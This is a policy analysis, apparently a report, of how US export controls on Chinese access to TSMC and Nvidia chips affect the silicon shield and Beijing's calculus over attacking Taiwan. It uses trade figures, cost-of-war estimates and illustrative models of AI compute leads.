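TSMC's revenue from Chinese customers greatly understates China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. According to Taiwan's official trade statistics, mainland China and Hong Kong took about 60% of the island's integrated circuit exports in 2020 and 2021, and a little over half in 2023 and 2024. Those exports were worth between $85 billion and $90 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, roughly nine times what Chinese customers paid TSMC.

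The gap has several causes. Customs officers record where a shipment goes regardless of who ordered it, so a Qualcomm processor bound for a phone factory in Shenzhen counts as an export to China. They also record close to the processor's full price, including Qualcomm's profit, while TSMC's accounts show only what Qualcomm paid for manufacturing. The trade figures also include chips from Taiwan's other foundries, memory that Micron makes in Taiwan, and dies from other countries that Taiwanese firms package. Some of what is shipped to Hong Kong, a trading hub, goes on to places outside China.

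Phone processors, memory and mature chips make up so much of the trade total that halving China's supply of AI chips would hardly change it. The trade figures therefore don't prove that China still has the leading-edge chips it wants, but they do show that Chinese factories would lose a great deal if shipments stopped. China's share of Taiwan's exports is falling, however. In 2025 the United States overtook China and Hong Kong as the largest market for Taiwan's exports of all goods, largely because Americans were buying AI servers.

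China still has nearly complete access to TSMC's mature chips. It also has many mature fabs of its own, so these would be the easiest Taiwanese chips for it to replace.

### Legal sales of Nvidia's chips

Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s to China in 2024. Each has only about 15% of the TPP of an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in its quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments.

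Washington let sales resume that August, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials later pressed companies to avoid the chip. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in its quarter to October 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

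Much the same happened with the H200. Soon after BIS opened a way to sell it to China in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had been told not to let it in. Later that month Beijing approved purchases of several hundred thousand, mainly for a few large internet companies. In February Nvidia told investors that Washington had licensed small amounts. It said it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

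Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls in the Biden White House, later told Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that he did not think any H200s had gone to China but expected some would. He estimated that the planned sales could add about as much computing power as China makes at home in a year. The chips' specifications support his estimate. Four hundred thousand H200s would have a combined TPP of 6.3 billion, compared with about 7.5 billion on paper for the 600,000 Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026.

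Beijing complicates the idea of an access share by turning away chips that China could have had. Alibaba and ByteDance have wanted more Nvidia chips than their government would let them buy, so the American rules are not the only reason China receives so few. An estimate of what China would lose in a war should still count only the chips that arrive.

The November rule left the policy on H200s unchanged.

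### Smuggled chips

Smugglers buy banned Nvidia chips, usually inside servers, through companies in third countries and move them to China with false paperwork. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips got into China in the three months after the US restricted the H20.

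The trade may have grown since. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to send Nvidia servers to China through a South-east Asian company, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The estimates vary so widely partly because prosecutions cover only the schemes that are detected.

BIS now requires licences for shipments to Brazil and four South-east Asian countries, which should make diversion harder because officials can check a buyer before the chips leave. National Law Review (2026) notes that the four Asian countries had become top-ten importers of American AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. But smugglers can move to countries not on the list, and people who already lie to exporters may lie on licence applications too.

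### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia's best chips to train a model without importing any. National Law Review argues that much of South-east Asia's demand for AI chips came from this rental business, which most companies believed was legal.

According to the Financial Times, ByteDance planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, including $6.8 billion for capacity outside China. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance would use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company there. Together those chips have a TPP of about 1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the 12 million threshold above which BIS now requires a licence.

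That limit is low by the standards of AI training. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. A data centre under the limit could offer Chinese customers just over a third of that. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may still approve some larger projects.

Before the November rule came out, McGuire told Mallaby that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. DeepSeek could still do so in data centres in the United States, which the rule does not cover. This may suit Washington, because it could cut off a customer there at any time, at least if the cloud company knew who the customer was. Mallaby doubted that the company would always know, since a Chinese AI company can rent through a front.

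Rented computing power belongs in the access share because Chinese companies are using chips made by TSMC. But Beijing can rely on rented chips less than on chips in its own territory, because in a war over Taiwan, Washington would probably cut off access to them in the first few days, whatever happened to TSMC's fabs.

### What SMIC and Huawei make at home

SMIC is the third-largest foundry in the world, with about 5% of the market and sales of $9.33 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce figures carried by Focus Taiwan. Chinese customers spent more than that at TSMC that year. Most of SMIC's sales come from mature chips. Export controls keep out of China the Dutch-built extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so SMIC makes its most advanced chips by repeating steps with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips.

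Losing TSMC set Huawei back in AI chips. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it. McGuire told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in autumn 2025 that Huawei then made no more AI chips until 2024, and that its 2024 chip was much worse than rival chips. Huawei's best chip at the time of the interview, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's three-year-old H100, and McGuire thought it was considerably worse in use.

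Huawei's published plans did not promise a better chip than the 910C until the end of 2027. McGuire calculated that by then Nvidia's newest chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, up from about four times in 2025. Manufacturing is part of the reason. McGuire thought SMIC was probably stuck at 7 nanometres, so Huawei could not fit many more transistors into the same space. SMIC has since improved a little. In December 2025 TechInsights found a Huawei phone processor made on a newer SMIC process, which it placed in the 5-nanometre class but judged less dense than TSMC's equivalent.

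Huawei's AI chip output is less certain. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about double its output in 2025, which implies roughly 300,000 that year. Output is limited because Huawei also needs SMIC's most advanced production lines for its phone processors, of which it makes more than 50 million a year. High-bandwidth memory is another limit, because foreign suppliers are no longer allowed to sell it to China.

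Nvidia made about five million AI chips in 2025, and McGuire thought each was five or six times as good as Huawei's. By that estimate, Nvidia would have produced 80 to 150 times as much total computing power as Huawei. McGuire allowed for a gap as small as ten times, because outside estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. Even with a tenfold gap, Huawei looks unable to catch up this decade. McGuire calculated that to match Nvidia in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million chips, which would take about 11 million wafers, compared with the 15 million TSMC shipped to all its customers in 2025.

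McGuire helped design the controls, which may incline him to think they work, and his figures are a year old. But the figures still fit most of what Chinese companies say about themselves. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, have said that a shortage of computing power holds them back.

### How much of China's AI computing power came from TSMC

Huawei's chips also relied partly on dies made by TSMC. In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers that TSMC made for Sophgo, which passed dies to Huawei, at about $500 million. At a typical price of about $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, that would be 50,000 wafers. Each has room for about 80 of these dies, so even if half were faulty, about two million would work, which fits the officials' estimate of more than two million.

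The origin of the AI computing power installed in China by the end of 2025 can be roughly estimated from these figures, in units of one H100:

- Two million TSMC dies are enough for a million 910Cs, which use two each. If a quarter failed in packaging, 750,000 would be left, worth about 590,000 H100s on paper.
- The H20s sold in 2024 and early 2025 add about 200,000.
- Smuggled chips add about 140,000 for 2024 alone, on the central estimate.
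- Huawei's output of 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 would be worth about 160,000 to 240,000 if SMIC had made every die. Some of those chips probably contained TSMC dies from Huawei's stock, which would lower SMIC's share.

By this count, 80% to 85% of the total came from TSMC. The count leaves out the Nvidia chips that China bought legally before October 2023, which would raise the proportion, and the AI chips that SMIC makes for other Chinese designers, which would lower it. A range of 75% to 90% seems reasonable.

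TSMC's share of the AI chips in China has probably fallen since. If Huawei met its target of 600,000 chips in 2026 using only SMIC's dies, and smuggling continued at the 2024 rate, the share would drop to about 60% by the end of the year. A large delivery of H200s would raise it again. Most of the AI chips running in China therefore still came from TSMC, though most of the new ones are probably Chinese-made.

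### Estimating the access share

Any estimate of the access share needs a figure for unrestricted demand. Huang said in August 2025 that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could sell competitive products there, and that the market might grow by 50% a year. He has reason to overstate this because he wants permission to sell to China, but Nvidia used to make 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue there, and the same share of current sales would be nearly $50 billion.

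China got $4.6 billion of H20s in 2025 and perhaps $4 billion of smuggled chips, if the Financial Times figure held for the whole year. Together these equal about 17% of that $50 billion. Including ByteDance's planned spending abroad would raise the share to about 31%. If other Chinese companies together rented as much as ByteDance, it would reach about 44%.

$75 billion is a fair starting estimate of demand since November. Smuggling at the same rate would supply about 5% of that. Four hundred thousand H200s at around $25,000 each would add 13%, and rented computing power licensed by BIS or located in the United States could add a few more percentage points.

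Phone processors and other leading-edge chips need a separate estimate. Foreign designers probably pay TSMC around $12 billion a year for chips that end up in products sold in China. Apple, at $3 billion, Qualcomm and MediaTek account for most of that. Chinese designers paid TSMC $4 billion to $7 billion in 2025. China's unmet demand is mainly Huawei's. Huawei spent nearly $5 billion at TSMC in 2019 and would probably spend at least that now. On these figures, China was getting somewhat more than three quarters of what it wanted until November. If BIS refused every licence for Chinese-designed chips, that share would fall to about half.

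| Chips from TSMC | Access share in 2025 | Access share since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, including rented computing power | 15–45% | 5–25% |
| Other leading-edge chips | 70–80% | 50–80% |
| Mature chips | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

The figure for other leading-edge chips is probably in the upper half of the range, because the industry expects BIS to license phone processors. The figure for AI chips depends more on Beijing, which could raise it within months by letting in the H200s that Chinese companies want to buy.

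## Why less access means less to lose

Several writers have concluded that each new American restriction reduces what Beijing stands to lose by attacking Taiwan, because a war can cut off only the chips that China was getting in peacetime.

### Hsu's and McKinney's warnings

Jason Hsu, a former member of Taiwan's legislature, raised the problem in a Project Syndicate commentary in late 2022, soon after the United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips. He argued that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips had helped protect the island, because Beijing could not take the factories by force and expect them to keep working. Controls that cut China off from advanced chips entirely could "leave China with nothing to lose by invading". Taken literally, the phrase is too strong, since China would still lose soldiers, trade and much else in an invasion. Hsu was also describing completely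 successful controls, and the actual controls have never come close to that for phone processors.

Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air War College, made a similar argument two years later in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). He and the political scientist Peter Harris had proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to disable its own chip plants if China invaded. Such a threat works only if China needs what the plants make. McKinney wrote that "the more export controls in peace, the less the technological shock" when war ends all access. The controls also push Chinese companies to find substitutes, which reduces their need for Western designs and Taiwanese manufacturing.

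McKinney and Harris worry about this partly because the military balance has changed. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney says an invasion would have failed at any time from the mid-1950s to about 2004, when Taiwan still had the better air force. China has since overtaken Taiwan and can threaten American aircraft carriers with missiles. Peace therefore depends more on Beijing choosing not to attack, and one reason for it not to attack is that it could lose trade and chips.

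Pham and Scholten (2026) make the newest version of the argument in *The Chain of Peace*. They think that by forcing China to replace foreign technology in peacetime, the restrictions have left it with less to lose from escalating. In their view, deterrence depends less on how much two countries trade than on whether either could replace what it buys or sells. Russia found other customers for its energy after 2022 without great difficulty, but China has no other supplier that could match TSMC's output of leading-edge chips.

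### How much the controls lower the cost of an attack

The controls reduce the last term in the comparison *p* × *G* + *D* > *W* + *a* × *V*, the chip loss. The loss of mature chips, which the controls barely restrict, can be counted in *W* with the other costs of an attack. We can hold the gains on the left-hand side fixed for now.

The effect of a lower access share depends on the size of *W*. In an example with invented numbers, if *V*, the value of a full supply, is 100 and the controls cut the access share *a* from 0.9 to 0.2, the chip loss falls from 90 to 20.

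| Other costs of the attack (*W*) | Total cost at 90% access | Total cost at 20% access | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,090 | 2,020 | 3% |
| 200 | 290 | 220 | 24% |

China loses 70 fewer units of chips in both rows. If its other losses from an attack would be very large, this reduction would make little difference to Beijing. If they would be modest, the controls have removed about a quarter of the deterrent.

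The example keeps *V* at 100, but the real value of these chips has probably risen a great deal since 2020 because of AI. If *V* was 20 then and is 100 now, a fall in access from 90% to 20% would leave the chip loss almost unchanged, at 18 before and 20 after. The growth in TSMC's revenue from Chinese customers since 2019 also suggests that China may have about as much to lose as it did before the controls. But it still has less to lose than it would have had without them, and that is the relevant comparison for judging the policy.

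### Why a cut-off deters only as a threat

A punishment deters if the other side can avoid it by behaving differently. Before the controls, Beijing could keep its full supply of chips by leaving Taiwan alone. Now it goes without most AI chips either way, so losing them is no longer a reason not to attack. In the worked example, Beijing has already lost 70 of the 90 units, and only the remaining 20 depend on whether it attacks.

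Research on sanctions supports this reasoning. A government that would rather give way than endure sanctions has good reason to do so before they begin. Most successful cases should therefore end at the threat, before sanctions are imposed, and *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) found strong statistical support for this. Its data came from economic and regulatory disputes, in which governments give way much more easily than they would over territory.

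The chip controls don't work as a bargaining tool in the usual sense. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, cites them in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024) as an example of sanctions with no real demand attached. Washington imposed them to hold back China's military and AI development, and has not offered to lift them in return for Chinese restraint towards Taiwan.

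The same logic applies to chipmaking equipment. Pham and Scholten believe that China is still deterred to a degree because it depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and on American design software. But China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so it would not lose access to them by attacking. It could still lose access to older lithography machines, spare parts, repairs and design software. Washington restricted the software and then lifted the restrictions in July 2025, which gave China something to lose again.

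Existing controls may help deterrence in one respect, by making further threats more believable. When Washington told TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer, TSMC did so within months. Beijing can hardly doubt that the United States could stop the rest of Taiwan's chip exports to China in a crisis. The threat is more credible than in 2019, but it covers fewer of the chips China wants.

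### What hope of regaining access is worth

Beijing has to compare an attack with the peace it expects over many years, during which the controls might change. If it thinks the controls could be relaxed, an attack would also mean losing the chips it hopes to receive later.

Suppose again that *V* is 100 and China gets 20% of the chips it wants, but Beijing sees a 30% chance of returning to 90%. China's expected supply in peacetime is then worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90, or 41. The prospect of regaining access roughly doubles what China would lose by attacking.

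Washington has reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips often enough that it could do so again, which gives Beijing some reason to hope for more access. Pham and Scholten report that about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, have been cleared to buy H200s.

The same reversals make restored access less valuable. Hsu argues in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that Chinese companies have learned how abruptly Washington can withdraw its chips. A company that builds its AI systems around Nvidia hardware risks losing the supply halfway through, so it may prefer a worse Chinese chip that it can count on. If a full supply of unreliable chips were worth only 60 to China, the expected value of peace in the example would drop from 41 to about 30. That is still more than the 20 that China would lose if it had no hope of restored access.

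Expecting to lose access can also make war more likely. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris 2024) draws on the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that trade restrains a great power only as long as it expects the trade to continue. Once its leaders expect to be cut off, they begin to see dependence as a weakness. The paper's extreme case is Japan before the Second World War, which chose a war it would probably lose rather than continue to depend on foreign powers. The comparison with China is limited because China is less cut off than Japan was. The United States stopped selling Japan the oil that its navy ran on, and Japan had no good substitute. China's armed forces can use chips made at home for most purposes, and the Chinese economy still has access to most of the foreign processors it needs.

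Copeland's theory shows why an estimate of the current access share is incomplete. Beijing could be getting three quarters of the phone processors it wants and still give them little weight when deciding whether to attack, if it expects Washington to ban them next. The rule of November 2026 probably strengthened that expectation, because it covered chips unrelated to AI.

### How Chinese chips reduce the loss

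The value of TSMC's chips to China depends on what Chinese companies would use in their place. Suppose that a full supply from TSMC is worth 100 compared with having no chips at all, and that Chinese foundries could provide 30 of that. Losing the full supply would then leave China 70 worse off, so *V* is 70. At an access share of 0.2, the chip loss is 14, instead of the 20 it would be without Chinese substitutes.

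Some of this substitution would have happened without the controls, because China had set a target of making 40% of its own chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. It missed that target by a wide margin, and CFR put the figure at closer to 16% in 2023. Chinese companies had little reason to buy domestic chips while TSMC's and Nvidia's were available, and the controls gave them one. Huawei had little choice but to buy domestic after 2020, and Chinese AI companies have had less and less choice since 2022.

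US bans on selling chips to China encourage it to make its own, while the bans on chipmaking equipment make that harder. The equipment bans have kept SMIC well behind TSMC, which has kept *V* high. If Washington wanted only to preserve China's stake in Taiwan's factories, it would do best to let China buy chips but not the machines to make them. It did roughly that before October 2022, when Chinese companies other than Huawei could still order from TSMC but SMIC could not buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

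China could also rely less on its own chipmakers in a war than in peacetime. SMIC still needs foreign parts and materials, which the United States and its allies would almost certainly stop supplying. China has had years to build up stocks, but it could not count on its present output for long. Bloomberg Economics (2026) allows for this problem. It assumes that Chinese manufacturers would be 30% short of chips in a war with the United States, even though it expects China to keep its own mature chips at home.

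The November rule may reduce China's dependence less than its severity suggests, because a phone maker that goes back to buying from Qualcomm or MediaTek is as exposed to a halt in Taiwan's chip production as it was before.

### What a war would cost apart from the chips

The main objection to Hsu's and McKinney's argument is that a war's other costs would be far larger. Published estimates of the total vary widely, but all are enormous.

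Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war with the United States over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year, or about $2.1 trillion of an economy worth a little under $20 trillion. A year-long blockade would cut it by 8.9%, or about $1.7 trillion. RAND, an American research institute, gave a much higher estimate in 2016, finding that a year of war with the United States would probably reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35%, as reported by Taipei Times (2022).

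| Scenario | Fall in China's GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long war with the United States (2016 estimate) | 25–35% | RAND, in Taipei Times |
| War with the United States, first year | 11% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Blockade lasting a year | 8.9% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Rising tension without a major crisis | 0.6% | Bloomberg Economics |

GDP leaves out much of what Beijing would risk. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund report by Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), uses a scenario in which China loses about 100,000 troops in a failed invasion. That number is an assumption, but it is a reasonable guide to the scale of loss that Chinese planners must consider. In the report's chapter on the economy, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest add that China has $3.1 trillion in overseas assets, much of which other governments could seize or freeze. McKinney and Harris warn that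 Washington could shut Chinese banks out of the dollar system. GDP estimates also cannot account for the possibility of a nuclear exchange.

The value of the AI chips that China no longer gets looks small next to these costs. With demand at $75 billion a year and an access share of 5% to 25%, those chips are worth $56 billion to $71 billion a year. If China were receiving them and lost them in a year-long blockade, the loss would add only 3% to 4% to Bloomberg's $1.7 trillion. This is close to the first row of the worked example.

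The purchase price probably understates what the chips are worth. Companies buy them because they expect to earn more than they pay, and Beijing also values AI for military reasons. If the chips were worth five times their price to China, losing them would add 16% to 21% to the cost of the blockade. There is no good way to choose this multiplier, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over how large it should be. People who expect AI to determine which country is most powerful would choose one far higher than five.

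Losing the supply of AI chips would also take longer to do harm. A phone factory has to close when it runs out of processors, but a data centre can keep running on the chips it has, often for several years. The loss would therefore be small in the first months, but it would grow if rivals could still get new chips and pulled further ahead.

### When chips make up most of the cost

In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, the 8.9% fall comes largely from the shortage of semiconductors and to a lesser extent from tariffs. Bloomberg assumes that a factory has to stop if it lacks a chip it needs, however cheap the chip is. Output of smartphones and other advanced electronics therefore falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%, in line with Taiwan's share of world production.

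This gives the silicon shield more weight than the objection allows, but it helps Hsu and McKinney less than it might seem to. China can still buy most of the chips in Bloomberg's estimate, such as Qualcomm's phone processors and the mature chips in cars, so the controls have hardly reduced that part of the loss. Bloomberg also used trade data from 2022, so its estimate is weak evidence of how the later controls changed China's position.

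In a full war, losing chips matters less because other losses overlap with it. Bloomberg assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops and that American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. A factory in Shenzhen that makes phones for export would have few customers, so a shortage of processors would do it little further harm. To avoid double counting, Bloomberg counts only the larger of the two shocks in each industry.

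In a short quarantine, Wright and Vest expect Chinese businesses' chip stocks to last several weeks, longer than they think Taiwan could hold out alone. Taiwan keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which fuels nearly half its electricity. If Beijing believed it could force concessions that quickly, it would expect to lose very few chips, with or without export controls.

Any reduction in China's dependence on the chips would therefore matter most in a blockade that lasts for months without turning into a war with the United States. Bloomberg thinks such a blockade would probably end sooner, with someone breaking it or Beijing lifting it.

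### Whether the chips affect Beijing's decision

In CFR's analysis, David Sacks (not the David Sacks who advised Trump on AI) doubts that chips do much to deter Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made semiconductors, and he thinks Beijing puts unification ahead of the economy. If he is right, cutting China's access to chips does little harm to deterrence.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* takes this further in a reply to McKinney and Harris. It argues that an invasion would show that China's political interests had overridden its economic ones, and concludes that Taiwan and the United States can raise the cost only by strengthening their military forces. Others similarly say that the economic costs are already "baked in" to Beijing's plans, a claim that RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) tries to answer.

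McKinney replies that Beijing has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because it expected to lose more than it would gain. The wish for unification explains why China might attack, but not why it has waited. Chips have been part of what China stood to lose for about the last 25 of those years. Harris adds in 19FortyFive's *How Taiwan Can Help to Deter a Chinese Invasion* that a leader willing to accept heavy losses to take Taiwan is not necessarily willing to accept unlimited losses. If he were, no deterrence, including military deterrence, could work.

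This answers the claim that costs are irrelevant, but it doesn't show how much a small change in them matters. In the first row of the worked example, the controls cut the total cost from 2,090 to 2,020. They change Beijing's decision only if Beijing values the gain from an attack between those two figures. If it puts the gain at 1,500, it stays at peace with or without the controls, and at 3,000 it attacks either way. For an outsider who thinks all gains from 1,000 to 3,000 are equally likely, the chance that the controls change the decision is 3.5%. In the second row, where *W* is 200, the chance would be about 23% if all gains from 100 to 400 were equally likely.

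McKinney says that the threat to disable Taiwan's chip machinery strengthens deterrence only "on the margin", and that its effect is hard to measure. The controls weaken that threat, so their own effect on deterrence must also be small and hard to measure. But even a chance of a few per cent would be worth worrying about when the outcome is a war on this scale.

Wright and Vest agree with Sacks about a major war. They think Beijing would start one only if it was already so committed that the economic consequences were secondary. But they expect most conflicts over Taiwan to begin with something more limited, such as a quarantine. In those conflicts, they think economic costs would restrain Beijing and push it to back down if the confrontation dragged on.

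Wright and Vest's main reason, which has little to do with chips, is that China has relied more on exports since its property market collapsed. Exports now account for about 20% of its GDP and 13% of its jobs. They think a threat to those sales would hurt far more than it would have five years ago. While the controls were reducing *a*, China's dependence on foreign customers was raising *W*.

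## Why China might want to deny the chips to rivals

An attack that stopped TSMC would hurt the United States and its allies as well as China, and Beijing might count its rivals' losses as a gain. This denial motive is *D* in the comparison *p* × *G* + *D* > *W* + *a* × *V*. The controls affect it because, when Chinese companies get few AI chips from TSMC, most of the damage a halt does to AI falls on their competitors.

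### Thompson's warnings

Ben Thompson raised the problem in *Chips and China*, published in his technology strategy newsletter Stratechery in October 2022, three weeks after the United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips. He argued that China had had good reason to keep TSMC in business, because it needed the best chips and TSMC made them. If Washington cut off those chips, he asked, "what use is TSMC to China?" Thompson had warned in 2020, after the ban on Huawei, that TSMC would become less of a deterrent. He now thought he had understated the danger, because China would gain a reason to target TSMC as it built up its own chip industry.

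Thompson also worried about mature chips. He estimated that Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC at the leading edge, so the United States could still have made respectable processors without Taiwan, but it would have found the older chips in cars and appliances much harder to replace. A new American plant for such chips could not match the prices of TSMC, which still runs a fab that it built in 1990 and paid off long ago. In 2019 American fabs had 9% of the world market for chips above 45 nanometres and 6% of the market for chips between 28 and 45. China's shares were 23% and 19%, and Thompson thought both had since grown by ten points or more.

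TrendForce's forecast that China will have about 53% of the world's mature capacity by 2030 supports him. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American carmakers would have to compete for the remaining supply, much of it Chinese. But the export controls have little to do with this. They barely restrict TSMC's sales of mature chips to China, so they have not reduced what China would lose if that supply stopped. At most, they pushed Chinese chipmakers to expand in older nodes, for which they could still buy American equipment.

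Thompson returned to the subject in January 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Thompson replied that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it depends on factories that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argued, China's "optimal strategy" would be to remove TSMC.

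In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggest that Beijing might see an attack as a way to achieve its older goal of unification and slow American AI at the same time. They say several times that politics will matter most. They think the gain from denying chips to rivals is unlikely to start a war by itself, but it could tip a decision that was already close.

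### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing power and adds 100 a year, all from chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. China has 15 units, makes 5 a year at home, and also gets some chips from TSMC. An attack then stops TSMC's production for two years, and nothing else changes.

| After two years | China gets 5 units a year from TSMC | China gets 45 units a year from TSMC |
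|---|---|---|
| No attack: United States | 300 | 300 |
| No attack: China | 35 | 115 |
| No attack: US lead | 8.6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Attack: United States | 100 | 100 |
| Attack: China | 25 | 25 |
| Attack: US lead | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

An attack that stopped TSMC would more than halve the American lead in computing power if China had little access to the chips, but would widen it if China had good access. The United States would lose two thirds of the computing power it would otherwise have had. China would lose 29% if it had been getting 5 units a year, and 78% if it had been getting 45. The lead shrinks only if the United States loses a larger proportion than China.

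The two effects cancel out when China gets 25 units a year, because the lead is 4 to 1 with or without the attack. If China wants 45 units in total, 25 is an access share of 56%. China's estimated access share for AI chips was no higher than 45% in 2025, and it has fallen since November. If the real figures resemble these, China's share is well below the point where it would lose more than it gained from an attack, and the controls have helped to lower it.

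The result depends on measuring the lead as a ratio. If Beijing looked at the difference in units instead, the attack would look attractive whether China had little access to chips or good access, because it would shrink the gap from 265 to 75 in the first case and from 185 to 75 in the second. Restoring China's access therefore reduces the denial motive under both measures but removes it only under the ratio. The ratio is the better measure for a race to build the most capable model, because each doubling of the computing power used in training tends to bring a similar improvement. The difference may matter more for how much work each country can get out of AI.

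### Whether a halt could put China ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a stronger claim than Thompson does. It argues that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's advantage in AI chips and give China a decisive lead in AI. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect an invasion to do far more damage to Western AI than to China's, and point out that China spends about as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in one-off subsidies under its CHIPS Act.

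The last point fits the example, but a reversal would take much more than a two-year halt, which would still leave China behind by 4 to 1. If the United States added nothing and China kept making 5 units a year, China would need 17 years to catch up. If China instead doubled its output every year, it would overtake the United States during the fifth year.

American chips would wear out over that time, which would help China. But SMIC relies on foreign parts and materials that it would probably lose in a war, so the assumption that its output would double every year looks optimistic. On these assumptions, stopping TSMC would give China a few years to narrow the gap.

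### What the motive requires

Denying the chips is a good reason to attack only if four things are true:

- A lead in AI changes the balance of power between countries.
- Beijing believes that it does.
- The American lead depends on a steady supply of new chips from Taiwan.
- The halt lasts long enough for the lead to shrink.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a decisive lead in AI might let a country find hidden nuclear submarines or make missile defence work. If the United States could do either, China's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. If Beijing expected that, *D* would be enormous, because without an attack China would depend on American goodwill.

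The evidence so far is mixed. Demand for computing power is high. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has told investors that cloud companies see chips as their main bottleneck, ahead of electricity. On 4 December 2026 he told a gathering of his largest American customers that he had no more wafers to share with them, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*.

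Yet a very large advantage in chips has given American companies only a small advantage in models. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put the best Chinese models a few months behind in August 2025, and the gap is still only months. The chip shortage does hurt Chinese companies, and DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked computing power. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI progressed so fast that the leader could turn it into a military advantage before anyone caught up.

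As for Beijing's view, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi Jinping and other leaders expect AI to match human intelligence soon.

### Data centres that already exist

If TSMC stopped production, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. The chart in *Superintelligence Strategy* that illustrates an invasion refers only to the loss of "new AI chips". Washington could also redirect computing power from chatbots and advertising to military work or to training one very large model, and would have good reason to if it feared falling behind. Researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, as DeepSeek did when it had far fewer than its American competitors.

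The halt would still do serious harm because much of the computing power American companies expect to use does not exist yet. In the example, their stock of computing power would have tripled in two years, and the attack prevents all of that growth. The harm would build gradually as companies put off larger models and old chips failed.

China would also lose the computing power that its companies rent abroad. If 5 of China's original 15 units were in foreign data centres, the American lead after the two-year halt would be 5 to 1.

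### How long the chips would have to stop

A short interruption would reduce the American lead only slightly. In the example, if TSMC stopped production for three months and then returned to full output, the lead after two years would be 8.1 to 1, compared with 8.6 to 1 without the attack. If the fabs needed three more months to restart, the lead would be 7.7 to 1.

This affects which kinds of attack the denial motive could encourage. A mild quarantine would not stop the chips, and a blockade would probably end within a year. Only destroying the fabs, in an invasion or a deliberate strike, would reliably keep the chips from reaching the United States for years. These attacks are also the most likely to bring American forces into the war, so the attacks with the largest gain from denial also have the largest *W*.

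### Chips made in Arizona

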